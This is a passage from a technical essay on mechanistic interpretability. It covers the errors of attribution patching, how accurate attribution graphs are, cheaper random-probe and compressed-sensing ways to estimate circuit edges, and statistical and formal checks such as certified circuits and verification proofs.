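In the earlier example, the second derivative is −2 and the change is 1, so this term is −1. Adding it to the estimate of 2 gives the correct answer.

Most of the curvature comes from the network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the component's own curvature as a correction gave worse results than no correction.

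Their method gets Hδ from a second backward pass, without writing out H. If the change is too large for one correction, they divide it into K steps and correct each step, so that the bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K². The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
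|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well on IOI except when it overshoots, as it does on Pythia-410M, and it barely helps on factual recall. Zhang and Wang write that one step reduces this error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but only one of the 14 model–task pairs in their main comparison improved by more than 62%.

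Errors in the first-order estimate can change which heads are included in a circuit. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranks 7th by its true effect on IOI but 27th by the first-order estimate, which is too small by a factor of 4.4. A cutoff at 20 heads therefore excludes it from the circuit. The correction moves it up to 12th. Averaging more random probes wouldn't have corrected the ranking, because the average converges to the first-order estimate.

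The errors also don't cancel across components or prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts of the same task. On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with spending the same compute on checking the largest estimates.

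Corrections learned from separate prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in average effects over many factual-recall prompts. If the errors had been independent noise around zero, there would have been little to learn.

### How well exact graphs predict interventions

The edges of an attribution graph have no first-order approximation error within the frozen model, because that model is already linear. The corresponding error appears when someone changes a feature in the original model and compares the result with the graph.

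Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the relative change in later features' activations. The rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72.

The agreement is good, but the test was somewhat favorable because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed during their perturbation experiments, as the graph does. They also point out that such experiments are nearly certain to confirm direct edges, which describe fixed linear effects. Predicting effects further along a path is a more meaningful test of the graph.

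The signs of strong direct edges are very reliable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, across three kinds of features, including single-token features and features for whole turns of a conversation. The predicted and observed signs agreed in nearly 100% of cases, and in at least 95% for every graph. Existing sign errors are so rare that errors added by probe noise would be noticeable. If an edge is twice as large as the standard deviation of its estimate, the estimate has the wrong sign about 2% of the time. If the two are equal, it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time.

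Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the original model and the error-corrected replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes.

Error nodes hide part of the computation too. In one graph built with a 10-million-feature transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the other 39% from error nodes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

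In other cases the graph is accurate but leaves out the interesting step, and would do so even if it were computed exactly or sketched perfectly. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

Features can also switch on or off after an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input. The ones Li used keep only the highest-scoring features at each position, for example 16 out of 32,768. Across five public pairs, removing one feature changed which features the next layer kept in 74% to 89% of cases.

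An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the same features stay selected. In one pair, its median error in predicting the new activations was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li reduced this error to 0.121 by using the same first-order predictions to select the features again. Independent probe noise of 0.25 would raise the error only from 0.739 to about 0.78, so the fixed selection is a much larger source of error than probe noise.

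Transcoders with an activation threshold may have the same problem, since their features also jump from zero to a positive value, but Li tested only autoencoders. More accurate activations didn't improve predictions of the output, and on subject–verb agreement the predictions became less accurate when Li put the reselected features back into the model.

### A noise budget for a sketched graph

The comparison between the original and replacement models gives a rough budget. A normalized squared error of 0.4 is a relative error of about 63%, so the one-third rule allows probe noise of about 21%. With random signs on the targets, reaching that level takes about:

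- 23 probes for an edge that carries half of its source's squared outgoing norm
- 200 probes for an edge that carries 10%
- 2,200 probes for an edge that carries 1%

Even with this generous budget, weak edges take many probes to estimate. The budget is only approximate, because Ameisen and colleagues measured the error over whole vectors of changes in the model's internal state, not for single edges. For a source with 7,500 targets, the same budget implies that reducing the total relative error over all its edges to 21% would take about 170,000 probes, far more than the 7,500 passes needed for an exact graph. Sketching is therefore practical for a source's few strongest edges, but not for all of them.

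The correlation of 0.72 gives another way to choose the number of probes. If probe noise is independent of everything else, the sketch's correlation with the interventions is 0.72 times its correlation with the exact influence scores. (This holds for linear correlations and only approximately for ranks.) A sketch that correlates at 0.97 with the exact scores would lower 0.72 to about 0.70, and one that correlates at 0.90 would lower it to about 0.65. The drop to 0.70 is probably too small to notice on 20 prompts.

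Both calculations treat the existing error as random. But suppose an edge has a systematic error of 0.3 on every prompt and independent probe noise of 0.3. After averaging over 100 prompts, the noise is 0.03 and the systematic error is still 0.3. More probes would barely reduce the total error, so a few exact interventions would be a better use of the compute.

Even small amounts of noise can distort pruning. In the earlier example with 20 real edges, noise of only 2% of each edge added enough false weight to outweigh the real sources, even though it was well within any budget based on the replacement model's errors. The one-third rule is therefore safe for reading individual strong edges, but not for pruning raw estimates by their share of the total.

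### Is an attribution graph a statistical estimate?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found "active" brain regions because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. To demonstrate this, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model that had random weights and had learned nothing. Parts of its activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive.

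They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against alternatives such as a network with random weights. Twenty random alternatives are enough for a significance level of 5%. For an attribution graph, a comparison with a shuffled prompt would take much less compute than one with a fully randomized model, which would need new transcoders.

Extra probes reduce only the uncertainty in the estimate. Even with a precise estimate, an explanation can fit the model badly or measure something other than what the researcher claims. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues are most concerned that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Networks often have redundant mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the same behavior.

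An exact attribution graph isn't an estimate. For a given model, transcoder and prompt, the same calculation always gives the same edges, so Hanna and Ameisen are right to call their values exact. A confidence interval for such an edge would have zero width. Changing the pruning thresholds shows how much a circuit depends on them, but it doesn't make the edges random. Parekh describes an edge's stability score as a frequency over the chosen settings, not the probability that the edge belongs to the circuit.

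Researchers also often use graphs to suggest mechanisms they then test by intervention. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues exempt this exploratory work from their framework. Requiring a significance test before looking at a graph would add work without making the later intervention more convincing.

The objection holds for the edges, but not for most of the conclusions people draw from them. Someone who says that a model answers questions about state capitals in two steps is generalizing from a few prompts to many, and that conclusion has sampling error even if every graph is exact. A claim that the model itself uses the mechanism also depends on how well the replacement model matches the original, and exact edges don't guarantee a good match.

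A sketch's edges are ordinary statistical estimates, because the researcher drew the random signs from a known distribution. The multiple-comparisons problem from the dead-salmon study therefore applies to them directly. With a million candidate edges and roughly normal noise, keeping the chance of even one false edge to 5% requires a threshold of about 5.5 standard deviations.

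## How can passes be spent better, and a sketched circuit checked?

The probe counts so far assume independent random signs and a plain average. Better methods could reduce these counts, in some cases tenfold or more, but each relies on structure in the matrix or the graph and saves little when that structure is missing. Researchers have measured these methods only on other problems, so the figures below for attribution graphs are calculated.

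### Measuring the strongest directions exactly

Hutchinson's estimate of a block's squared size is noisiest when a few directions dominate. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, find those directions, measure them exactly, and leave only the rest to random probes. To estimate the trace of a matrix M:

1. Multiply M by a third of the probes. The results lean towards M's strongest directions.
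2. Turn the results into unit vectors at right angles to each other, and use another third of the products to compute the part of the trace along these vectors exactly.
3. Use the last third for an ordinary Hutchinson estimate of what remains.

If the first two steps remove the r strongest directions, no remaining direction can account for more than 1/r of the trace, because each of the r removed directions was at least as strong. Plain probes work well on what remains, so the number of products needed for a relative error of ε falls from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε. Meyer and colleagues prove that no method based only on such products can do much better.

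Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, give the constants. For a typical (root-mean-square) relative error of ε, Hutch++ needs at most 5/ε + 7 products, while plain probes need up to 2/ε². For the squared size of a Jacobian block, M is J′J, so each product takes a forward and a backward pass. A plain probe needs only the backward pass:

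| Typical relative error | Passes with plain probes | Passes with Hutch++ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22 | 48 |
| 10% | 200 | 114 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 1,014 |

In the worst case, Hutch++ saves passes only when the error must be below about 16%. This fits Hazelden's finding that a simpler estimator was faster for rough answers.

Hutch++'s 1/ε guarantee requires a positive semidefinite matrix. For other matrices, the error can be as large as ε times the sum of the singular values, which may far exceed the trace. With a probe in the residual stream, a single edge is the trace of ce′, where c is the source's contribution, and the sum of singular values is ‖c‖‖e‖. If the cosine between c and e is 0.05, that sum is 20 times the edge. Hutch++ would be pointless here anyway, because ce′ has rank one, and finding its single direction means carrying c forward to the target, which already gives the exact edge.

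Hutch++ uses some probes only to find strong directions and others only to measure the remainder. *XTrace* (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) uses every probe for both. It leaves out one probe, finds the strong directions with the others, and estimates the remainder with the one left out. It repeats this for every probe and averages the results. An algebraic shortcut avoids extra matrix-vector products.

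One test of XTrace used a matrix from quantum physics with 262,144 rows, whose eigenvalues drop by a factor of 4,600 after the 19th. With ten matrix-vector products, XTrace and Hutch++ both had errors about 100,000 times smaller than Hutchinson's. With 40, XTrace was 240 times as accurate as Hutch++, because it had found enough directions to cover the first 19 eigenvalues. Power-law spectra like those of transformer Jacobians have no such drop, so the gains there should be much smaller. The survey by Epperly and colleagues shows that the choice of method hardly matters when the eigenvalues fall slowly.

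### Removing patterns that many sources share

The same idea can reduce the noise in a whole table of edges, with one row per source and one column per target:

1. Run a few backward passes with random signs on the targets.
2. Find the patterns across sources that dominate the results, and turn them into perpendicular unit vectors.
3. Run one forward pass for each pattern, using its entries as weights on the sources. This gives the pattern's exact combined effect on every target.
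4. Estimate only the remainder with random signs.

The noise in an edge then depends on what remains of the source's outgoing norm. In the earlier example with a stretched direction, estimating an edge of 0.3 to within 20% took about 33,000 probes, compared with 900 without that direction. Three backward and three forward passes would find the direction and remove most of its effect, lowering the count to about 900 to 1,800 for an average source. Removing the shared direction would also keep unrelated sources from getting nearly identical errors. XDiag, also from the *XTrace* paper, uses this approach to estimate the diagonal of a general square matrix.

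This works only if many sources share the same strong patterns. Suppose 1,000 sources each have one strong edge, and each edge goes to a different target. Plain probes do well because each source's effect is concentrated, but no small set of patterns describes the table, so the extra passes don't help. Attribution libraries would also need a forward-mode routine.

A sketch can be checked against the target's input without an extra pass, because the model's ordinary run has already computed that input. Apart from any bias, the target's incoming edges should add up to it. In the toy example from the start, the three edges were 1.5, 0.1 and −0.32, which sum to 1.28. If a sketch gives 1.9, 0.4 and −0.1, its sum is too high by 0.92. Subtracting a third of this from each estimate gives about 1.59, 0.09 and −0.41, which are all closer to the true values.

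With thousands of sources and independent errors, each source's share of the correction is too small to help. The correction works much better when the errors are correlated. If all sources have equal outgoing norms and their errors have a correlation of 0.98, it removes about 98% of the variance.

The sum can also reveal bugs. Before the program discards impossible edges, the error in a target's estimated sum depends only on the probe signs and the other targets' inputs. Both are known, so the program can calculate exactly what the error should be. If the actual error differs, the code has a bug.

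### Orthogonal and grouped probes

Independent sign vectors overlap by chance, which wastes some of their information. The columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s, are at right angles to one another, so using every column once cancels the noise completely. If we choose p of the T columns at random and also flip each target's signs at random, the variance is (T − p)/(T − 1) times the variance with independent probes.

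For 7,500 targets, the next convenient Hadamard matrix has 8,192 columns. Using 100 of them as probes lowers the variance by about 1% compared with the same number of independent random probes, and using 4,096 halves it. The estimates become exact at 8,192 probes, but the exact method needs only 7,500 passes. Orthogonal probes therefore do no harm, but they barely help at the probe counts where sketching saves compute.

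Choosing columns carefully can help much sooner if the pattern of strong interactions is known. *Hierarchical probing for estimating the trace of the matrix inverse* (2013) gives the example of a square grid whose points interact only with their neighbors. On a 32 × 32 grid numbered row by row, computing the exact trace takes the first 64 Hadamard vectors. If the points are instead colored like a checkerboard, and all the red ones are numbered before the black ones, two vectors are enough.

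The disadvantage is that the noise cancels only when a set of vectors is complete. According to *Probing and graph coloring techniques for trace estimation in Lattice QCD* (2026), the first vectors of the next set raise the variance, so a researcher can't stop partway through a set. Features in a language model also have no grid that shows in advance which ones interact.

Another option is to divide the targets into groups and run separate probes for each group. An edge then receives noise only from the source's edges to other targets in the same group. This helps only if the groups separate targets that share strong sources. Random groups don't help, because with ten groups each has a tenth of the noise but also only a tenth of the probes.

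Suppose 3,000 targets are spread evenly over 30 tokens, and 80% of each source's squared outgoing norm goes to targets at its own token. We can form 100 groups with one target from each token and run one probe per group. For edges within a token, the variance is about a fifth of what 100 ordinary probes would give. The variance doesn't improve for edges between tokens, because each group still contains one target at the source's own token.

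Random signs are still necessary within a group, because without them the errors can all add up in the same direction, and more passes can't reduce them. *Analysis of stochastic probing methods for estimating the trace of functions* (2023) found that signs are also better than Gaussian entries here.

### Solving for a few strong edges

Averaging discards useful information because it treats a source's other edges as noise. Each stored number y(s) is exactly the signed sum of the source's edges, so we can treat the stored numbers as equations and look for a short list of edges that satisfies them.

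For example, if a source has a single edge of 6, every probe returns 6 or −6, and the sequence of signs matches the one assigned to the edge's target. After 20 probes, the chance that any of the 7,499 other targets has the same sequence, or the same sequence with every sign flipped, is about 1.4%. Averaging the same probes would leave phantom edges to nearly all of those targets.

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. It shows that the number of probes needed to recover a source's k nonzero edges among N targets is proportional to k·log(N/k). For ten edges among 7,500 targets, k·ln(N/k) is about 66, and the constant of proportionality is typically 2 or more. A hundred or two hundred probes could therefore recover all ten edges exactly.

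Real sources probably also have a long tail of weak edges. One can still find the strongest edge, subtract its contribution from the stored numbers, look for the next, and refit all the edges found so far after each step. For edges of sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first nine account for 94% of the squared outgoing norm. Once they are subtracted, separating the 10th edge from the 20th takes about 300 probes instead of 5,200. With 300 probes and roughly normal noise, each of the top ten edges also exceeds the largest false estimate expected at its step, so the method should mostly pick the right edges.

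This is the largest saving for typical sources, and it needs no extra passes. However, subtracting a false edge adds error to every later step. The formal guarantee is also weak when the tail is long. A standard bound on the error is proportional to the sum of the remaining edge sizes divided by √k, which is about 2 in this example, twice the size of the strongest edge. If a source has 1,000 equal edges, k·ln(N/k) is already about 2,000 before the constant, so recovery saves few passes over the exact method.

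The problem is easier when someone already knows which edges could be nonzero. Epperly and colleagues report a 2026 result by Amsel and others for tables in which at most k known positions in each row can be nonzero. A number of Gaussian probes proportional to k/ε gives an approximation close to the best possible with nonzero entries only in those positions. This could help re-estimate a circuit whose edges an earlier graph has identified.

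### Screening with probes, then computing exactly

A sketch doesn't have to supply the final edge weights. It can simply show which targets deserve an exact pass:

1. Run about 200 probes over all 7,500 targets.
2. Discard estimates that are mostly noise, compute each node's influence, and select generously, for example the top 1,000 nodes when the circuit will keep 750.
3. Run an exact backward pass for each selected node.
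4. Subtract these nodes' exact edges from the stored numbers, and re-estimate the edges to all the other targets. Removing the selected targets also removes the noise they caused.
5. Add any nodes that now score near the cut, and repeat.

If a probe takes twice the compute of an average exact pass, this takes as much compute as about 1,400 exact passes, less than a fifth of what the full graph needs. Every edge between selected nodes is exact, so the only mistake probe noise can cause in the circuit is leaving out a node that belongs there. Wrongly selecting a node adds only one pass, so the selection should be generous.

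Probing can stop when no confidence interval crosses the cut. The width of an edge's interval depends on its source's outgoing norm, which the same sketch estimates. With 200 probes, the typical error in each source's squared norm is at most 10%, however large the other sources' norms are. With very few probes, though, random signs can fail badly. If a source has two equal edges, a sign probe returns zero half the time, so two probes miss the source a quarter of the time. Two Gaussian probes estimate the norm to within a factor of ten with 99% probability, according to Epperly and colleagues.

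The intervals must also allow for the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any error among 7,500 nodes to 5%, they must extend about 4.5 standard errors on each side, or 5 if we check for convergence ten times. For traces, *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) gives an adaptive method that automatically splits products between finding directions and measuring the remainder, and stops at a chosen error with a controlled chance of failure.

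Some intervals will never separate, because neighboring nodes near the cut may differ by less than 1%. Computing those nodes exactly is better than adding more probes.

Exact expansion by influence, which works outward from the logits, may already be the better method. For the same compute, it could explore 1,400 nodes instead of 1,000, with no random error. Screening is worthwhile only if expansion misses important nodes. Expansion can underestimate a node's influence by at most h, the chance that the backward walk defining influence reaches a feature whose incoming edges are still unknown. This is because any missing influence must come from walks through such a feature.

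If h is 2%, there is almost nothing left to find by probing, but if it is 40%, it makes sense to probe the unexplored targets, and the explored ones will add no noise. In the image model that Mazur and colleagues studied, tripling the number of exact passes barely improved the predictions of interventions. Expanding first is therefore a sensible default, followed by probing if h is still large.

### Checking the sketch

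Some circuits will still depend on estimated edges. The following checks use progressively more of the analysis, and two of them need no new passes:

| Check, in order | Extra passes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a random sample of targets exactly | 50 to 300 | Rare failures |
| Compare two independent halves of the probes | None | False hubs that appear in both halves |
| Resample the probes and prune again | None | False edges with large estimates |
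| Leave borderline edges undecided | One for each target computed exactly | Errors far from the cut |
| Intervene on the model | One forward pass per intervention | Errors in effects nobody tests |

The random sample comes first because it compares the sketch directly with the truth. A researcher should choose the targets and define a failure before looking at the results. For example, a failure might be a target whose true strongest source isn't among the sketch's top three. If none of 50 targets fails, the failure rate across the graph is below about 6% with 95% confidence. If none of 300 fails, it is below 1%.

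If large targets matter more, the sample can include them more often. Dividing each result by its chance of selection keeps the estimate correct on average. Bakong and colleagues use this correction when they randomly skip parts of a backward pass.

Another way to check a sketch that removes shared patterns is to drop one probe, build the approximation from the others, and see how well it predicts the dropped probe's result. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) uses this leave-one-out approach to estimate the error of randomized matrix approximations.

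A researcher can estimate the noise in every edge by splitting the probes into two halves and comparing the estimates from each. Half the difference between the two estimates has the same standard deviation as the error in the full average. The researcher should compare the circuits from the two halves edge by edge, because the same false hubs can appear in both lists of nodes.

We can also use the two halves to remove most of the false weight that distorts pruning. We multiply the first half's estimate of each edge by the sign of the second half's, instead of taking absolute values. The signs agree for a strong edge, so the product gives its size as usual. If an edge doesn't exist, the signs are unrelated and the product averages to zero.

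In the earlier example with 20 real edges, 5,000 near-zero edges added false weight of about 4. If the errors are independent, this method reduces that false weight to zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. But it also removes most of the real weight in very weak edges, so the total is too low when there are many of them.

The third check resamples the stored probes with replacement, re-estimates the edges and prunes again. Repeating this 1,000 times gives each edge a survival frequency. Parekh's stability scores instead come from changing the pruning thresholds. Survival frequencies measure how far an estimate is from the cut, not whether the edge is real. If an edge's true weight is zero but its estimate is three standard errors from zero, and the cut is at two, the edge survives about 84% of the time. Among a million edges with zero true weight, about 2,700 would have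 estimates at least that far from zero.

Choosing edges with half of the probes and calculating survival with the other half avoids most of this problem. A missing edge that got through the first half has about a 2% chance of exceeding two standard errors again with the same sign.

### Leaving borderline edges undecided

A pruned circuit normally forces a yes-or-no decision on every edge, including those the data can't settle. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a third option. They address a different kind of instability, the changes in a circuit when someone changes the examples used to find it:

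1. Delete each example with a fixed probability q, and run any circuit-discovery method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each neuron or edge enters the circuit.
3. Certify a component as in the circuit if its chance of inclusion is above a threshold τ, such as 95%. Certify it as out if its chance of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the final circuit.

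A statistical test accounts for the limited number of runs and the number of components. The theorem then states that, with 99.9% confidence, no certified decision changes if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ)/log q, rounded down

The formula holds because a run that deletes all r edited examples isn't affected by them, and this happens with probability q^r. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − q^r. If the rate starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as q^r is at least 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95, the largest such r is 1 for q = 0.6 and 59 for q = 0.99.

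This argument proves slightly less than the theorem states. The majority decision stays the same, but the rate could fall below τ. Editing the dataset can't switch a certified component from in to out, but it could make that component undecided, which would remove it from the circuit.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and gpt2-small. For each test, they reported the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy:

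| Model and test | Ordinary circuit: accuracy, size | Certified circuit: accuracy, size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 83%, 70% of neurons | 95%, 34% of neurons |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 60%, 40% | 94%, 34% |
| gpt2-small, IOI | 100%, 30% of edges | 100%, 13% of edges |
| gpt2-small, IOI-Hard with distracting text | 85%, 30% | 91%, 30% |
| gpt2-small, Greater-Than | 100%, 4% | 100%, 1% |

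The image results are less impressive than they look. Each circuit was for one class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The full ResNet-101 model classifies only 7% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, so a circuit that classifies 94% correctly doesn't reflect how the model handles them. The smaller language circuits are better evidence that abstaining removes unnecessary parts.

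The largest guarantees for language are also doubtful. Each task had 100 prompts for finding the circuit, and two of the three tasks used q = 0.99. A run would then keep one prompt on average, and 37% of runs would keep none. An edge couldn't reach an inclusion rate of 85% or 90% unless the circuits from empty runs also included it, or the program treated those runs specially. The IOI result, which guarantees stability against nine edits, is more believable because q = 0.95 leaves about five prompts per run.

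The method gives very consistent results. Across 40 random seeds on ImageNet, pairs of certified circuits for the same class had an average overlap of 0.973. Certified circuits were also more accurate than circuits from a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the improvement didn't come from averaging alone.

The program stored each image's scores and reused them across runs, so finding one certified circuit took 2.4 seconds instead of about 17 minutes. Finding an ordinary circuit took one second. Resampling a sketch is also fast because it reuses stored results and runs no new backward passes.

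The three-way decision can be applied to probe noise, but its guarantee doesn't carry over. A graph for a single prompt has no dataset to delete examples from. We could delete probes instead, but the theorem would then guarantee only that the circuit stays stable if we replace a few probes, not that it matches the exact graph, since a false edge can also be stable. Estimating the true inclusion rate would take many fresh sketches, and 100 sketches of 200 probes each would take 20,000 passes, more than the exact graph needs.

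For a sketch, it makes more sense to decide each edge by its confidence interval. An edge is in if its whole interval lies above the cut, out if it lies entirely below, and undecided otherwise. Unlike Anani and colleagues, a researcher with a sketch can resolve the undecided edges, because one exact pass settles all the edges into a target. If there are too many undecided edges to compute, the circuit diagram can show them as dotted lines.

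### Interventions and formal proofs

The final check is to change the model's activations and see whether the circuit predicts the results. Switching off one source and running the model forward shows that source's effects on all targets at once, so it is a good test of apparent hubs. If the researcher keeps the model frozen, the same pass gives the source's exact outgoing edges. Without freezing, the pass also tests how well the transcoders match the original model.

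Strong edges in exact graphs almost never have the wrong sign, so if several do in a sketched circuit, probe noise is a likely cause. To look for missing nodes, one can keep only the circuit active and compare the output with the full model's, using random node sets of the same size as a control.

Interventions test a limited number of cases. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use neural-network verification to prove that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs. They join the model and the circuit into one larger network, and a verifier proves that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in the range. A second version proves that the output stays close when the components outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the range could produce.

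They also prove different kinds of minimality, which pruning thresholds don't guarantee. Suppose a circuit combines three components by XOR, an operation in which two identical inputs cancel. The first component carries the answer, and the other two are identical. Removing either identical component alone breaks the circuit, so both appear necessary in a test that removes one component at a time. But removing both together leaves the right answer.

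These proofs have no sampling error, whereas Anani and colleagues' certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. Hadad and colleagues prove that a fixed circuit behaves like the model, while Anani and colleagues certify that the same components would be chosen after small changes to the examples. The proofs take much more compute, and Hadad and colleagues tested them only on small vision models. Ensuring that no single component is removable can take a number of proofs proportional to the square of the network's size, or around nine million for a graph of 3,000 nodes.

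The proof doesn't depend on how someone found the circuit, so a verifier could check a circuit found with a noisy sketch. Verification isn't yet practical at the scale of language models, so checking their circuits requires exact passes and interventions.
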